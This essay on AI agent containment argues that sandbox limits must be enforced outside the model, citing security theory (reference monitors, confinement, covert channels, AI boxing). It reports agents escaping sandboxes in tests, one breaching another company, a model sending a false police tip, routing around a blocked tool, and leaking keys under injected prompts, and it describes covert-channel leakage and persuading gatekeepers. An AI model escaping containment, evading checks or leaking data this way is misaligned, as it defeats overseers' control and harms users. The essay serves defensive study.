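# Containment that does not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries: the engineering principle and its limits

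## What containment is, and what it means for it not to depend on the model

Containing an AI agent means limiting what it can reach or change, whatever it tries to do. This has become more important because language models now run commands, edit files and call online services for their users, as well as answering questions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company's engineers would have rejected outright giving their model, Claude, enough access to take down an internal service. That level of access is now routine. According to the paper, better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the damage a single failure could do, which containment is meant to limit, has grown with the access.

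Many security engineers believe these limits must work even if the model looks for a way out. The principle needs careful wording because developers use "sandboxed" for arrangements that rely on very different things to contain the model.

### Terms

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, Raftari (2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the state of its surroundings, forms a plan, calls a tool, records the result and starts again. An accounts department might use an agent to open a mailbox, read the attached suppliers' invoices and enter each one in the accounting system.

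A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks the software running in it can use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model requests, such as editing a presentation. A sandbox for the invoice agent might contain the invoice folder and a connection to the accounting system, but nothing from payroll.

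The department would also give the agent a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that come before any task. These might tell it to enter the invoices and never change a supplier's bank details. If a clerk asks the agent to forge a receipt, it will probably decline. This trained habit of declining certain requests is called refusal. A classifier is a separate model that checks inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks some of them. Here it might hold back a payment ten times larger than the supplier's usual bill.

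In a prompt injection, the agent reads material containing hidden instructions and may follow them as if they came from its user. An invoice, for example, could include an instruction in tiny print to replace the supplier's account number. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, such as a fault in the program that opens the attachments.

### The principle

A limit counts as containment only if it would still hold against a model that tried to cross it. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, says isolation must be "independently enforced, not agent-enforced" (CoSAI, 2026).

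The test separates enforced limits from stated ones. An enforced limit comes from something outside the model, so the model cannot lift it by deciding to. A stated limit exists only as words given to the model or as training, and it holds only if the model complies. Raftari notes that a written statement of scope does not constrain a program until somebody translates it into identities, network routes, permissions and policy that a machine can execute. A written rule that an agent has obeyed ten thousand times is still a stated limit, because compliance depended on the model each time.

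The line is drawn here because a harmful action can have several causes, and the people who build the boundary do not know in advance which one they will meet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) applies the same security requirements whether a prohibited action comes from outside manipulation, a model's error or misaligned objectives. Anthropic gives the example of passwords and access keys. If these never enter the sandbox, no careless user, inventive model or attacker can extract them from it. Training protects less evenly against these causes. *Parallax* (2026) points out that a model that reliably refuses to write instructions for a weapon may still delete files if an injected text convinces it that the deletion is routine maintenance.

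A model need not be malicious to cross a boundary. CoSAI attributes the crossings it reviewed to goal-directed persistence, in which an agent keeps pursuing its task when a boundary is in the way. A model can also take an unwanted action that its instructions don't prohibit. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that a Claude model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police while working through example tasks on web pages. Its instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

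Training and instructions also help a great deal. After its July 2026 incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure it should not touch, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the commercial product's system prompt and surrounding software. The effect varies by model, however. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tested several remedies on Claude models in deliberately weakened sandboxes, including a description of the sandbox with six written rules. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the newest models with these rules still went outside the sandbox in about 2% of cases or fewer, while the older Claude Mythos 5 did so in nearly a quarter. A developer who relies on a stated limit should therefore measure its effect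 again for every new model.

An enforced limit can still fail. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) states that sandboxing works only if every relevant effect of the agent's actions passes through the controls. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns that more advanced agents could find and exploit flaws in sandboxes, and has built a benchmark to measure whether agents can do this.

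The principle requires containment that does not depend on the model's compliance, though any software boundary still depends on how capable the model is. Engineers distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do when it tries, from its propensity, which is how often it tries in a given setting. A stated limit depends on propensity. An enforced limit does not, but a model that is better at finding software flaws is more likely to find one in the software that contains it. A sandbox that contained last year's model therefore needs new tests before it is used for a more capable one.

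Containment also doesn't settle what an agent may do with access it legitimately has. CoSAI deals separately with a consumer agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking through an interface it had permission to use. The system lacked a control on authority over other people's bookings, which a tighter sandbox would not have supplied.

### Example: "you have no internet access"

Suppose a developer puts this sentence in an agent's system prompt. The agent might be running on any of three different machines, and for each one the developer can ask what would have to fail for the agent to reach the internet.

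One form of containment is the air gap, in which the machine has no network connection, whether by cable, radio or virtual link. However many connections the agent attempts, data can get out only if a person connects the machine or carries a disk away from it. Governments and defence organisations already use air gaps for sensitive work. Olson argues in *OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows AI is getting too hard to contain* that a physical air gap would almost certainly have kept OpenAI's agents from reaching another company in July 2026. She also notes that air gaps are expensive, slow work down, and make it hard for researchers to fetch what they need during a test.

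In another case the machine has a connection, and a filter blocks outgoing traffic, which engineers call egress. The filter usually works from an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations with everything else blocked. The filter may contain a zero-day, or an administrator may have misconfigured it so that it permits traffic it was meant to block, even if the software has no flaw. A permitted destination may also provide a route to blocked ones, as happened in OpenAI's July case, where the sandbox allowed one service for installing software packages and that service had a zero-day. All the hardware and software that must work correctly for a limit to hold is its trusted computing base, and the filter's is much larger than the air gap's. But people can inspect, test and repair every component in it, and none of those components depends on the model choosing to comply.

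In the remaining case, the connection works normally and the only restriction is the sentence telling the agent not to use it. The agent can break this restriction without any component failing. If it misreads the sentence, follows an injected instruction, or decides that its task justifies trying the connection, its request goes out like any other.

The sentence is also weak because it describes a situation without forbidding anything. An agent that tests the connection and finds it working has discovered an error in its briefing, but arguably hasn't disobeyed anyone. Something close to this happened in cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's models. The prompt described an offline simulation, but the environment had a live connection, and Raftari recounts that a model that encountered real infrastructure took it for part of the exercise. "Do not use the internet" would be a better sentence,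 but it would still be a stated limit rather than an enforced one.

The three machines produce the same record as long as the agent attempts no connection, so the developer cannot tell from a long period of good behaviour which one is in use. Someone has to test the boundary, and CoSAI recommends doing this with an automated check before every run to confirm that the sandbox blocks what its policy prohibits.

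### What the common safeguards depend on

The same question, what has to go right, sorts the safeguards that developers commonly use.

| Safeguard | What has to go right | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and trained restraint | The acting model recognises the harm and declines | The action looks legitimate to the model |
| System prompt | The acting model follows the instructions | A gap in the wording, or a prompt injection |
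| Classifier | A second model judges each item correctly | The harmful item looks ordinary |
| Monitor | A model or a person notices in time, and someone acts | The alert comes late, or staff misjudge it |
| Human approval | A person reads and understands each request | Approval becomes a habit |
| Isolation of files and programs | Software and settings are sound | A flaw or a misconfiguration |
| Network rules | Software and settings are sound, and permitted destinations are safe | Misuse of a permitted channel |

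Refusals, trained restraint and system prompts are stated limits because they work through the acting model. Isolation and network rules do not need its cooperation. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of defences, similarly distinguishes policies that operate on an agent's reasoning or output from sandboxes, which isolate the environment where its actions run.

Classifiers, monitors and human approval belong between these groups. They don't need the acting model's consent, and an action that a classifier blocks does not run. But each of them depends on a judgement about the particular action, and some judgements will be wrong. Anthropic reports that the classifier that approves commands in its coding product stops roughly 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If each overeager action had an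 independent 17% chance of getting through, five attempts would give a 61% chance that at least one did. Attempts by one model resemble each other, so the true figure will differ, but a persistent agent is clearly more likely to get an action through than the rate for a single attempt suggests.

People may not do better. Users of the same product approved about 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each one as the requests increased.

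A harmful action can also look normal to a reviewer. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prepared prompt into the coding agent. The prompt included, among ordinary set-up steps, an instruction to collect stored access keys and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have helped, by keeping the keys out of reach and blocking the outgoing message whatever its purpose.

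*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the stronger conjecture that persistent attackers will always get around defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. The classifier figures above neither prove nor refute this, but they do support Anthropic's more modest advice about its own classifier, which is to use it as one layer inside a sandbox and never as a substitute for the sandbox.

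A safeguard can also move to a different category in the table. Some products let an agent request permission to run a command outside the sandbox. For that command, the safeguard is human approval instead of isolation, and it is no more reliable than the person granting the exception, who may click "allow" because they are tired.

### Why capability tests remove safeguards

Before releasing a model, developers try to find out the most harmful things it could do. Refusals make this harder, because a model that declines to attack a computer system scores zero even if it could have succeeded. A classifier that interrupts the attempt causes the same problem. The undetected ability matters because, as CoSAI notes, further training can remove a model's restraints entirely.

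Tests of dangerous capability therefore often run with refusals reduced and classifiers off. The cybersecurity test behind OpenAI's July incident was set up this way to estimate the models' maximal capability (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI's August technical report, the models also lacked the system prompts and the automatic review of risky actions that customers' agents have. Anthropic also ran its Siren sandbox tests without product safeguards. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) explains that the aim was to measure the model's own conduct, or propensity, rather than its maximal capability.

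In terms of the table, such a test removes most of the upper rows, so containment depends mainly on isolation and network rules. These controls are also under more strain than usual, because a cybersecurity test directs the agent to find and exploit flaws in software, and the sandbox is software too. A customer's agent that exceeded its limits would normally have to get past its training, its instructions and a reviewer before the sandbox mattered, whereas in the test the sandbox matters from the first attempt. OpenAI acknowledges in its plan of action that research of this kind needs environments with strong isolation, designed on the assumption that any single part may fail.

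Monitors are an exception, since a monitor that alerts staff without interrupting the agent does not affect the score. In other parts of its research, OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on the evaluations involved in the July incident. It now requires them whenever a model at or above the level of GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, uses tools in an evaluation.

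## The argument from computer security: assume the program will try to leave

Computer security engineers were designing for programs that try to cross their limits long before language models existed. Their reasoning comes from military computing in the 1970s and, earlier, from the study of ciphers. Most of it also holds for AI agents, but some of the old rules are harder to apply to them.

### The reference monitor

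In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and many of these people would write and run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that the operating systems then on sale gave limited protection against accidents and virtually none against a user who deliberately attacked them. People who suggested that a user might be a spy were often told that this was paranoid, so Anderson's panel used the term "malicious user" to avoid arguments about motive. The panel did not need to know whether an attacker was a foreign agent or a disgruntled employee, because either could attack the system by writing a program.

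The panel's proposed defence was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every request a running program makes against a list of what the program's user may do. If a program asks to write to a file that its user may only read, the monitor refuses. Anderson set three conditions:

- Nobody can tamper with the monitor, whether by hand or through a program.
- The computer invokes it for every request, including those of the operating system itself.
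- It is small enough for people to test and analyse it fully.

The size condition was a response to operating systems of more than 100,000 instructions, which nobody could check completely. Anderson held that a failed attempt to break into a system gave no grounds for certifying it, because an undiscovered route might still exist. The same applies when a developer asks a model to break out of a sandbox and it fails.

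When the untrusted program is a language model, these conditions rule out written instructions as a monitor. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compared coding agents with operating systems and concluded that rules in a prompt meet none of the three. The model can call a tool without consulting the rule, software that shortens a long conversation may drop it, and nobody can prove how the model will apply it. They also looked for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had a full counterpart in agents, while 65, most of them protections, had none. They attribute the gap to agent products being designed as if the model were a cooperative component, whereas operating systems are designed for programs that may be hostile.

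A check outside the model also has to cover every way the model could take the blocked action. The file-editing tool in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, refuses to write outside the project folder. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model used another tool to write the file outside the folder in all five runs. In four of them, the file-editing tool had already refused. The check worked, but it covered only one tool when it should have covered the whole process.

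If the monitor is a classifier, some of its judgements will be wrong. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can build provable defences on such a component.

*Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor for agents' tool calls that is designed to block forbidden calls even when the agent deliberately proposes them. The monitor's core has machine-checked proofs, but they do not cover the choice of rules. If the application's developer leaves out a rule, the monitor cannot enforce it.

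### Least privilege, fail-safe defaults and complete mediation

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder explained that it is hard to show a system is secure because it must prevent all unauthorised use, and proving that it does means showing that its builders have anticipated every possible threat. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, they offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Three of these principles matter most for agents.

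Least privilege means every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it does not assume a hostile program.

Limiting a program to the permissions it needs is easier for an ordinary app than for an agent. An app's developer knows what the app does and can list its permissions in advance, whereas an agent's job depends on what the user asks for. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to post a comment on one issue in GitLab, a website for managing software projects. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, and nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions should change, and software has to work out the new ones when the agent's context already contains text from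 strangers. Current products set permissions more crudely. When Li and colleagues had coding agents start helper agents, a helper could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could, in all 45 runs.

Under fail-safe defaults, such as an allowlist, a system grants access only where somebody has given permission, so anything that nobody considered stays closed. Saltzer and Schroeder's reason is that people soon notice when a rule wrongly refuses something, but a rule that wrongly allows something can survive for years because normal use never tests it. Instructions to an agent often work the other way, listing what the agent must not do and leaving the rest open. The Claude model that sent a false tip to the police used a form that its instructions had not mentioned.

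The same principle applies when a control fails. Li and colleagues fed five kinds of faulty reply to the model-based monitors in Claude Code and in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Both monitors blocked the pending action every time.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and shutdown. Resuming a saved session is a form of recovery, and all three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested failed this requirement by loading a forged record of an earlier conversation as if the user had written it.

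Developers also have to decide where to put the check. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and nobody can express a rule such as "may comment but not delete" in terms of where a click lands. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a sandbox that checks the messages the browser sends to the website, because these show what the click would do. Even checking every access does not solve the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from passing on information it is allowed to read.

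### Kerckhoffs's rule

A sandbox should not depend on the model's ignorance of how it works. Cryptographers rejected this kind of protection in the nineteenth century. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher, including that the system must not require secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key, which the users can change, should be secret. Kerckhoffs added that this did not require anyone to doubt the honesty of army staff, since a secret held by enough people could come out in any engagement that one of them takes part in.

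Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) likewise assumes that the enemy knows the system. Shannon called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because users should expect others to find out their system eventually.

For an agent, Kerckhoffs's rule means designing the boundary as if the model had seen its design. The model may in fact have seen it, because Anthropic published the code of Claude Code's sandbox so that others could audit it, and published code can end up in the training data of later models. An agent can also examine its surroundings, and Anthropic has seen a Claude model identify which benchmark it was taking. In the first version of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the model had no awareness that it was in a sandbox. This may have helped, but a boundary that depended on that lack of awareness would break the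 rule.

The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because a secret key still protects a cipher whose design everyone knows, whereas a sandbox relies mostly on its software and settings being correct.

### The premises of the argument

These rules describe how to build a boundary for a program that will try to leave. They don't explain why anyone should assume this of a model that usually behaves well. The case for doing so has four premises:

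1. Developers cannot measure an agent's propensity to cross a boundary well enough in advance.
2. Propensity shifts with the task, the prompt and the training.
3. Agents run a very large number of times.
4. One success may be enough to cause serious harm.

If all four hold, the developer cannot rely on the model's good behaviour alone to prevent the harm and needs a boundary that still works when the model misbehaves.

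A low rate of escape attempts is hard to measure. If a developer watches *n* independent runs and sees no attempt, they can rule out only rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, and excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with harmful outputs that have probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where simple sampling is computationally infeasible.

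Researchers have better methods than waiting for an attempt, which counts against the premise. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even when the chance is tiny, and uses these estimates to predict the highest chances among a far larger number of queries. Such methods may improve, but for now they have clear limits. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports estimates that vary substantially between models and between sets of prompts. In tests with *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that find examples of a chosen behaviour, no earlier training method beat a simple baseline that collects real examples by repeated sampling and then trains a model on them. This baseline takes the most computation for the rarest behaviours.

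The evidence that propensity shifts between settings is stronger. Li and colleagues ran the same model in three coding products and recorded whether it contacted an internal network address. It did so in five of five runs in Codex CLI, one of five in Gemini CLI and none of five in Claude Code. Five runs are too few to distinguish one from none, but the gap between five and none is unlikely to be chance. Li and colleagues suspect the products' system prompts and tools caused the difference, though they did not test these separately. OpenAI's finding that a product's system prompt and software can cut the rate more than a hundredfold is consistent with this. With shifts this large, even a perfect measurement would describe only the setting in which it was made.

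A popular product is clearly run a large number of times. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur often enough to matter once the public uses a model. The assumption of many runs is weaker for a laboratory that runs a dangerous test a few hundred times. In such a test, however, the developer has often reduced the model's refusals and told it to attack software, so attempts to leave may be common even though runs are few.

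The weakest premise is that one successful escape may be enough for serious harm, because the harm depends on what the agent finds outside. Anderson noted that the military did not generally treat an accidental disclosure as a total disaster, since the person who saw the secret was usually harmless. An agent that leaves its sandbox and reaches an empty test machine has done little damage. Kerckhoffs addressed a similar argument, that a cipher needs to hold for only three or four hours because orders soon go out of date. He replied that some messages matter for longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it.

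The premise therefore holds for only some agents. But to make it false for a particular agent, a developer has to keep access keys and important systems out of the agent's reach, and doing that reliably requires another enforced limit.

### Expected escapes

A short calculation shows how the premises combine:

expected escapes = runs × chance of trying × chance of success if tried

Suppose an agent runs 100,000 times and tries to leave in 1 run in 10,000. The developer should expect 10 attempts, and at least one is almost certain. How many succeed depends on the boundary. The figures are illustrative and assume independent runs.

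| Chance of trying | Chance of success if tried | Expected escapes in 100,000 runs | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Certain (stated limit only) | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Certain (stated limit only) | 0.1 | About 10% |
| Every run tries | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | Almost 100% |

Training that makes attempts a hundred times rarer reduces the chance of escape as much as a boundary that is a hundred times harder to cross, so the formula is no reason to neglect training. The only reason to favour the boundary is that engineers can inspect and repair its software, while the chance that the model tries to cross it may change with the next prompt.

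The bottom row shows the literal case of the assumption, in which the program always tries to leave. A boundary that stops 999 attempts in 1,000 would let through 100. Reducing the expected number to 0.01 would require a boundary that stops all but 1 attempt in 10 million, and showing this by testing alone would take about 30 million test attempts without an escape. The assumption is therefore less useful as a forecast than as a design rule that the boundary should not depend on the model's restraint.

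Attempts against the same sandbox are not really independent. A success rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean that the sandbox has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw this model can find, and that every attempt succeeds if it does. With 10 expected attempts, the expected number of escapes is still 0.01, but there would be no escapes in 999 cases out of 1,000 and about ten in the remaining case.

The expected number of escapes rises if later runs learn about the flaw. Kerckhoffs described the same problem with ciphers, where an enemy who has deciphered one message can instantly read any other that uses the same key. Agents can also pass on what they learn. In Li and colleagues' tests, text that an agent saved to a memory file reappeared in the model's input at the next session in all three products. Suppose a run finds the flaw halfway through the 100,000 runs and saves a note about it. If the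 note raises the chance of an attempt to 1 in 100 and makes success certain, the remaining 50,000 runs will produce about 500 escapes.

Shared flaws can also help the defender, because one repair protects every later run. But someone has to notice the first escape, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned that discovery is hard to guarantee because a clever attacker can erase the traces.

### The cost of designing for the worst case

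A developer could accept all of this and still object that worst-case design ignores evidence of how models behave. Most agents do what their users want in most runs. If a model has behaved well a million times, a boundary designed for a hostile model may block a lot of useful work and prevent very little harm.

Containment takes effort and can block legitimate work. Two of the Air Force commands that Anderson's panel consulted estimated that less than one per cent of their data was classified, yet both had to make considerable system-wide efforts to protect it. *Kairos* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with agents. A monitor that can only allow or refuse an action has to decide at once, often without knowing what the user intended, so it must err towards refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through. Anthropic adds that the loss from not deploying agents grows as they become able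 to do the work of a whole team.

The main reply is that the same boundary also limits a model that is confused or that an outsider has hijacked. A model's record of good behaviour with ordinary users is weak evidence that it will resist hijacking, because the outsider chooses what the model reads and can keep trying. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one prompt-injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. Protection against mistakes is not enough either, because the operating systems that Anderson examined had some and it did little to stop deliberate attacks.

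A boundary can also make an agent more useful. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%, because the agent could work inside the sandbox without asking about each step. *Kairos* proposes holding an agent's changes in a separate copy and checking them before they take effect. This is more efficient than blocking each action in advance when violations are rare, as they arguably are for agents that mostly follow their users' intent. Evidence of good behaviour can therefore help a developer choose an efficient control, as long as the control still works when the agent behaves badly.

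This argument doesn't justify the tightest possible boundary for every agent. Saltzer and Schroeder called their principles warnings rather than absolute rules, and accepted that a designer might review a violation and find it unimportant. That may well be true for an agent that summarises public web pages on a disposable machine. A violation is harder to dismiss when the agent holds the keys to a company's servers, because even a few escape attempts could do harm. Even 10,000 runs without an attempt would be compatible with about three in the next 10,000.

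## What theory says a boundary cannot guarantee

Checking every request does not stop a program from passing on what it has permission to read. The invoice agent, for example, needs suppliers' bank details to do its job, and almost anything it does afterwards could in principle reveal something about those details.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who must give confidential data to a service program owned by someone else and wants to be sure the program will not send the data to its owner. He defined confinement as constraining a program while it runs so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. The definition covers every program, including one written to leak data. It does not require that a program still work when confined.

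Lampson also noted that a customer can usually tell from the wrong output when a program does its job badly, but a leak generally leaves no sign. When a company uses an AI agent, the company is the customer, and an outsider who plants a prompt injection can take the place of the dishonest owner.

Forbidding a program to call any other program is enough to confine it, provided that it keeps no memory between calls. Lampson considered this rule impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. It suits agents even less, since they work by calling tools and can keep notes between sessions. Lampson therefore let a confined program call others if they were also confined or if the customer trusted them. The supervisor, his term for the core of the operating system, has to be trusted. Like Anderson's reference monitor, it stands between the program and everything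 else, and it has to block every channel through which data could leave.

Lampson sorted these channels into three classes:

- **Storage channels** use storage that the supervisor maintains, where the program can write something and an outsider can later read it.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as its bill. A strict format can cut the information hidden in a bill to a few bits or tens of bits, but reducing it to zero takes far-reaching measures.
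- **Covert channels** were never meant to carry information. Lampson's example is the program's effect on the load of the machine.

According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Repairing every flaw in a sandbox, including zero-days and misconfigurations, would therefore still leave its covert channels open.

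Lampson thought a supervisor could block storage channels with fairly straightforward techniques, once somebody had found them all. For the other classes, the customer has to determine everything the program puts into the channel. This is possible for a bill if the owner publishes the prices and the customer works out the total. For a covert channel, the supervisor has to force the program's visible effects to match a pattern the customer has set, perhaps by slowing the program down or adding needless disk activity. Hiding the program's activity this way uses machine time and capacity.

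Lipner, commenting on the paper in 1975, concluded that closing covert channels seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", according to lecture slides from Purdue University that quote him. One remedy would be to show each program a virtual clock that depends only on that program's activity. Lipner was unsure this could work, because users can also tell the time from outside the system.

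Even an operator willing to accept these drawbacks could not be sure of having closed every channel. Lampson thought it unlikely that anyone could rigorously identify all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding approach of limiting how much information the covert channels can carry.

How much a capacity limit helps depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a channel carries a 256-bit encryption key in 4 minutes 16 seconds and about 10.8 kilobytes in a day. A one-terabyte file would take about 250,000 years. Even at one bit per hour, the key would leak in less than 11 days. A capacity limit can therefore protect a very large file, but a short key is safe only if it never enters the sandbox. Anthropic recommends keeping passwords and access keys out of the sandbox.

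Covert channels are a smaller worry for most agents than this arithmetic suggests. A covert channel needs a receiver that knows where to look and how to read the signal, and an agent working alone may have none. The channel also lets the agent send information but not act outside the boundary. Most importantly, an agent with an ordinary way to send data doesn't need a covert one. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* notes that a malicious user with a high clearance can likewise disclose secrets without a covert channel. If the invoice agent can send email, the first thing to examine is what it can put in an email.

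### Proposals to put an advanced AI in a box

Researchers who worry about AI more intelligent than people have long discussed "boxing" such a system, which means keeping it on isolated hardware with a narrow channel to its operators. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed an "Oracle AI", which does nothing in the world except answer questions, and found that even this design presents considerable challenges.

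The main difficulty is that the system's answers are a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense. If people read and act on them, the system affects the world through its readers, however well its hardware is isolated. Leaving the answers unread would prevent that influence, but it would also remove the reason to run the system.

Operators can narrow the channel. An answer of *n* bits is one of 2ⁿ possible messages, so ten yes/no answers allow only 1,024. This leaves very little room for a persuasive argument, but the answers can still do harm, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on the decision that follows. A single false "yes" could do serious harm if the question was whether a new drug is safe.

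Agents produce far more output than an oracle of this kind. A coding agent that writes 500 lines of about 40 characters, at 8 bits each, produces 160,000 bits. A covert channel at one bit per second would take almost two days to carry as much. If a developer then runs the code on their own computer, it runs with the developer's access. Although the sandbox has worked as designed, safety now depends on how well somebody checked the code.

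In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) treated boxing as a security engineering problem. They assumed that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system comparable to a person at most cognitive tasks, might hack computers on the internet, hide dormant copies of itself, or falsify tests to make researchers think it was safe. Their guidelines sort containment by how much it burdens researchers.

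| Level | Examples | Who would accept the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes | Researchers who don't expect human-level AI and want a simple set-up |
| Medium | No information about the researchers kept between runs, independent supervision in real time, specialised hardware | Researchers who know they may be dealing with human-level AI |
| Heavy | A few yes/no answers in shuffled order, computation on encrypted data, a very inaccessible data centre | Probably nobody who has to keep up with competitors |

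The sandboxes described so far, including those for dangerous-capability tests, consist mostly of measures that Babcock and colleagues called light. They thought such measures could reduce the risk from less powerful systems but were unlikely to hold a superintelligent one. In the previous two years, people had found critical vulnerabilities in every major sandboxing and virtualisation product the group examined, and the rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. The group thought it was probably feasible to fix all the flaws that a human could easily find, but saw no reason to expect the repaired software to withstand an intelligence greater than a human's.

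Babcock and colleagues also had reservations about air gaps, because disconnecting a machine from the internet doesn't protect the tests running on it, the systems that monitor those tests, or the hardware from modification. A developer could keep a model on the machine and still get untrustworthy test results. They therefore wanted boundaries inside the system as well, so that the AI could not disable its own monitors. They recommended layering several dissimilar mechanisms, which security engineers call defence in depth, so that one flaw would not defeat the containment.

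Stricter containment can reduce security if it makes a system hard to work with. Babcock and colleagues warned that a researcher who reaches the limits of an awkward system may break something essential to security to keep working. A measure that is stronger in theory may protect less in practice than a weaker one that people leave switched on.

For language models, Kerckhoffs's rule is a safer guide than the guidelines' proposal to withhold information about the containment from the AI. Babcock and colleagues argued that this was more feasible than ordinary secrecy because researchers control everything the AI learns from, but language models learn from too much public text for researchers to control it all.

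Babcock and colleagues saw containment as a way to test and develop systems that would eventually be safe for other reasons, not as a long-term solution. They thought this testing was needed because developers were very unlikely to get those systems right at the first attempt. This purpose is more modest than confining a superintelligence forever, and closer to what laboratories use sandboxes for today.

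### The AI-box experiments

Operators are also part of the boundary if they can remove it. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tried to show that a sufficiently intelligent system could persuade its operators to release it. He played the AI in two private text chats, each with a different volunteer as the gatekeeper, who could release the AI or refuse. Each chat had to last at least two hours. Both gatekeepers released the AI, even though Yudkowsky had promised to pay the first $10 and the second $20 if they refused.

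Yudkowsky wrote down a fuller set of rules after these games. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper real money or favours, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release by accident does not count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree. Yudkowsky defended the secrecy by saying that sceptics who read a transcript would insist that the argument would never have worked on them.

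The secrecy also hides how the gatekeepers were persuaded. The arguments used may also work on a trained operator, or they may have worked only because the gatekeepers knew it was a game. Yudkowsky described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two, for a total of three releases in five games. With one persuader and so few volunteers, that rate is almost no guide to how often a real operator would give in.

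If the players' reports are honest, the games refute the claim that nobody could ever be persuaded, but they don't show that persuasion would defeat a well-designed procedure. A laboratory could require several people to agree to a release, which Yudkowsky suggested but had not tried, or it could give the person reading the output no power to release anything. However, the games left out some routes that a real system might use. For example, under the written rules, a gatekeeper who accepted a dangerous blueprint from the AI would still have won.

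For today's agents, users' habit of approving requests is a better-documented weakness than their susceptibility to persuasion. The Claude Code users who approved nearly every permission request did so without lengthy persuasion.

### The undecidability result

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle, however carefully people build the checking program. Their proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can do this for every program and input.

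The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker. Given any program and its input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T with an input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, carries out a harmful act.
3. The new program does harm if T stops, and does no harm if T runs forever.
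4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops. Since T and I could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. No perfect checker can exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, which would make its behaviour as hard to predict as that of programs in general.

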